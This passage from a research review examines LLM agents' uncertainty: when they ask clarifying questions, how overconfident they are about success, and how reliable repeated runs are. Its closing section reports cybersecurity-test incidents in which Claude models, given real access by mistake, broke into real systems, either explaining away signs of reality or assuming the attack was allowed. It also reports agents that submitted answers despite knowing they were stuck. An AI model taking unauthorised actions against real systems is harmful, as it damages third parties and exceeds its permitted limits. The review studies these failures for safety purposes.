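Training improved the agent's questions and its success rate on new tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. But the reward is the same for every piece of missing information, regardless of how much the answer would change the result. This suits a test in which all the missing information is critical, but in ordinary work it could teach an agent to ask about unimportant details.

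*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a separate component that asks the user a question when missing information makes a tool call fail. Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty, but an answer can reduce uncertainty without improving the decision. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, for example, most of the uncertainty about rewards did not affect the best policy.

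### Do agents know when they will fail?

Agents can also be unsure whether their actions will work. An agent is *well calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Current agents are mostly far too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but achieved it only 22% of the time. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long tasks, agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but they succeeded on only 31% of the tasks.

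Some models overestimate their chances of success more than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chances on command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but not by enough, and the overestimates grew to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

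An agent's estimate of its chance of success does not always improve as it works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for an estimate after every tool call on about 500 programming tasks. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

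An overconfident agent undervalues asking the user questions. Suppose an agent gives itself a 77% chance of success when the true chance is 22%, and an answer from the user would guarantee success. The agent will estimate that the answer raises its chance of success by 23 percentage points, when the true gain is 78. In practice the answer would help less, because some failures come from a lack of skill. A single confidence score combines the risk that the agent has misunderstood the request with the risk that it can't do the task, and asking the user helps mainly with the first.

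Better training might help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier calibration training covered single answers rather than eventual success on a long task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead fits a simple statistical model to features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the language model was about its early steps. This method does not rely on the agent's own estimate, but it needs past runs with known outcomes.

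### Right once or right every time

Running a model repeatedly is another way to detect uncertainty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 136 easy problems, each in four slightly different versions. It used six answers to each version to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two figures were 91% and 63%.

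Errors cluster on particular questions, so a model that is right 91.2% of the time gets 16 answers in a row right much more often than the 23% expected if its errors were random. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions with mixed results. Running a model several times would therefore expose only some of its weaknesses. Using a different model does not always help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial problem.

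These were single questions, answered without tools. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had failed, so the error rates are higher than for typical easy questions. Most mistakes involved misreading images. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model either missed a changed detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead, or accepted a false premise, without noticing that the situation was new.

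Agents are also poor at predicting how much their own results would vary. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), a supervising agent estimated how often a repeated data analysis would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and at 0.18 when there was none.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

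An agent may guess when it should ask because it did not notice that it was missing information, or because it noticed and carried on anyway. These two failures need different remedies, since better estimates of its uncertainty do not help an agent that ignores them.

Barkan and colleagues found evidence for the first kind of failure by offering models coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. The models could solve only half of the tasks. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their estimates of their chance of success, but those estimates were too high. For example, an estimated 70% chance implies an average gain of $0.40 per contract, but the average gain is zero if the true chance is 50%. The tasks were short, and the models could not use hidden reasoning before deciding.

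Trinh and colleagues found that the GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked from false assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often, but in 45% of the cases that a judging model classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of a more serious case, involving four incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Its Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, and they broke into real systems.

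In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Its reasoning clearly judged only about 1% of the pieces of evidence to come from real systems. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece on its own, they judged 79% to come from real systems. A strong initial belief in the simulation does not easily justify this difference. A Bayesian agent that starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation needs only seven independent signs of reality, each twice as likely in the real world as in a simulation, to find the real world more probable. Claude Mythos 5 instead explained such signs as features of a very realistic simulation, much as the robot in the weekend example treated its owner's objections as slips.

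Anthropic then replayed the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At one decision point, this raised the share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, as it had before. If harming a real system is a hundred times as bad as failing the exercise, an agent should stop once the probability that the system is real exceeds about 1%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from continuing on its original route.

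This looks like a failure to act on uncertainty, but the evidence is inconclusive because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions. The model's answers also varied with the wording of the question, and Anthropic considers its measurements of the model's internal activity only weak evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. The model touched the company's system in 69% of replays, but this fell to 23% with a notice that access was forbidden and to zero with a direct instruction. Its mistake was about its constraints, so a better way to detect simulations would not have helped.

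A third model had lost access to its assigned target before it attacked other systems. When Anthropic replayed that moment and added an option to end the task without penalty, the model chose that option every time. Some of the harm may therefore have occurred because the agent was uncertain and had no acceptable way to stop.

In a simulated copy of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test.
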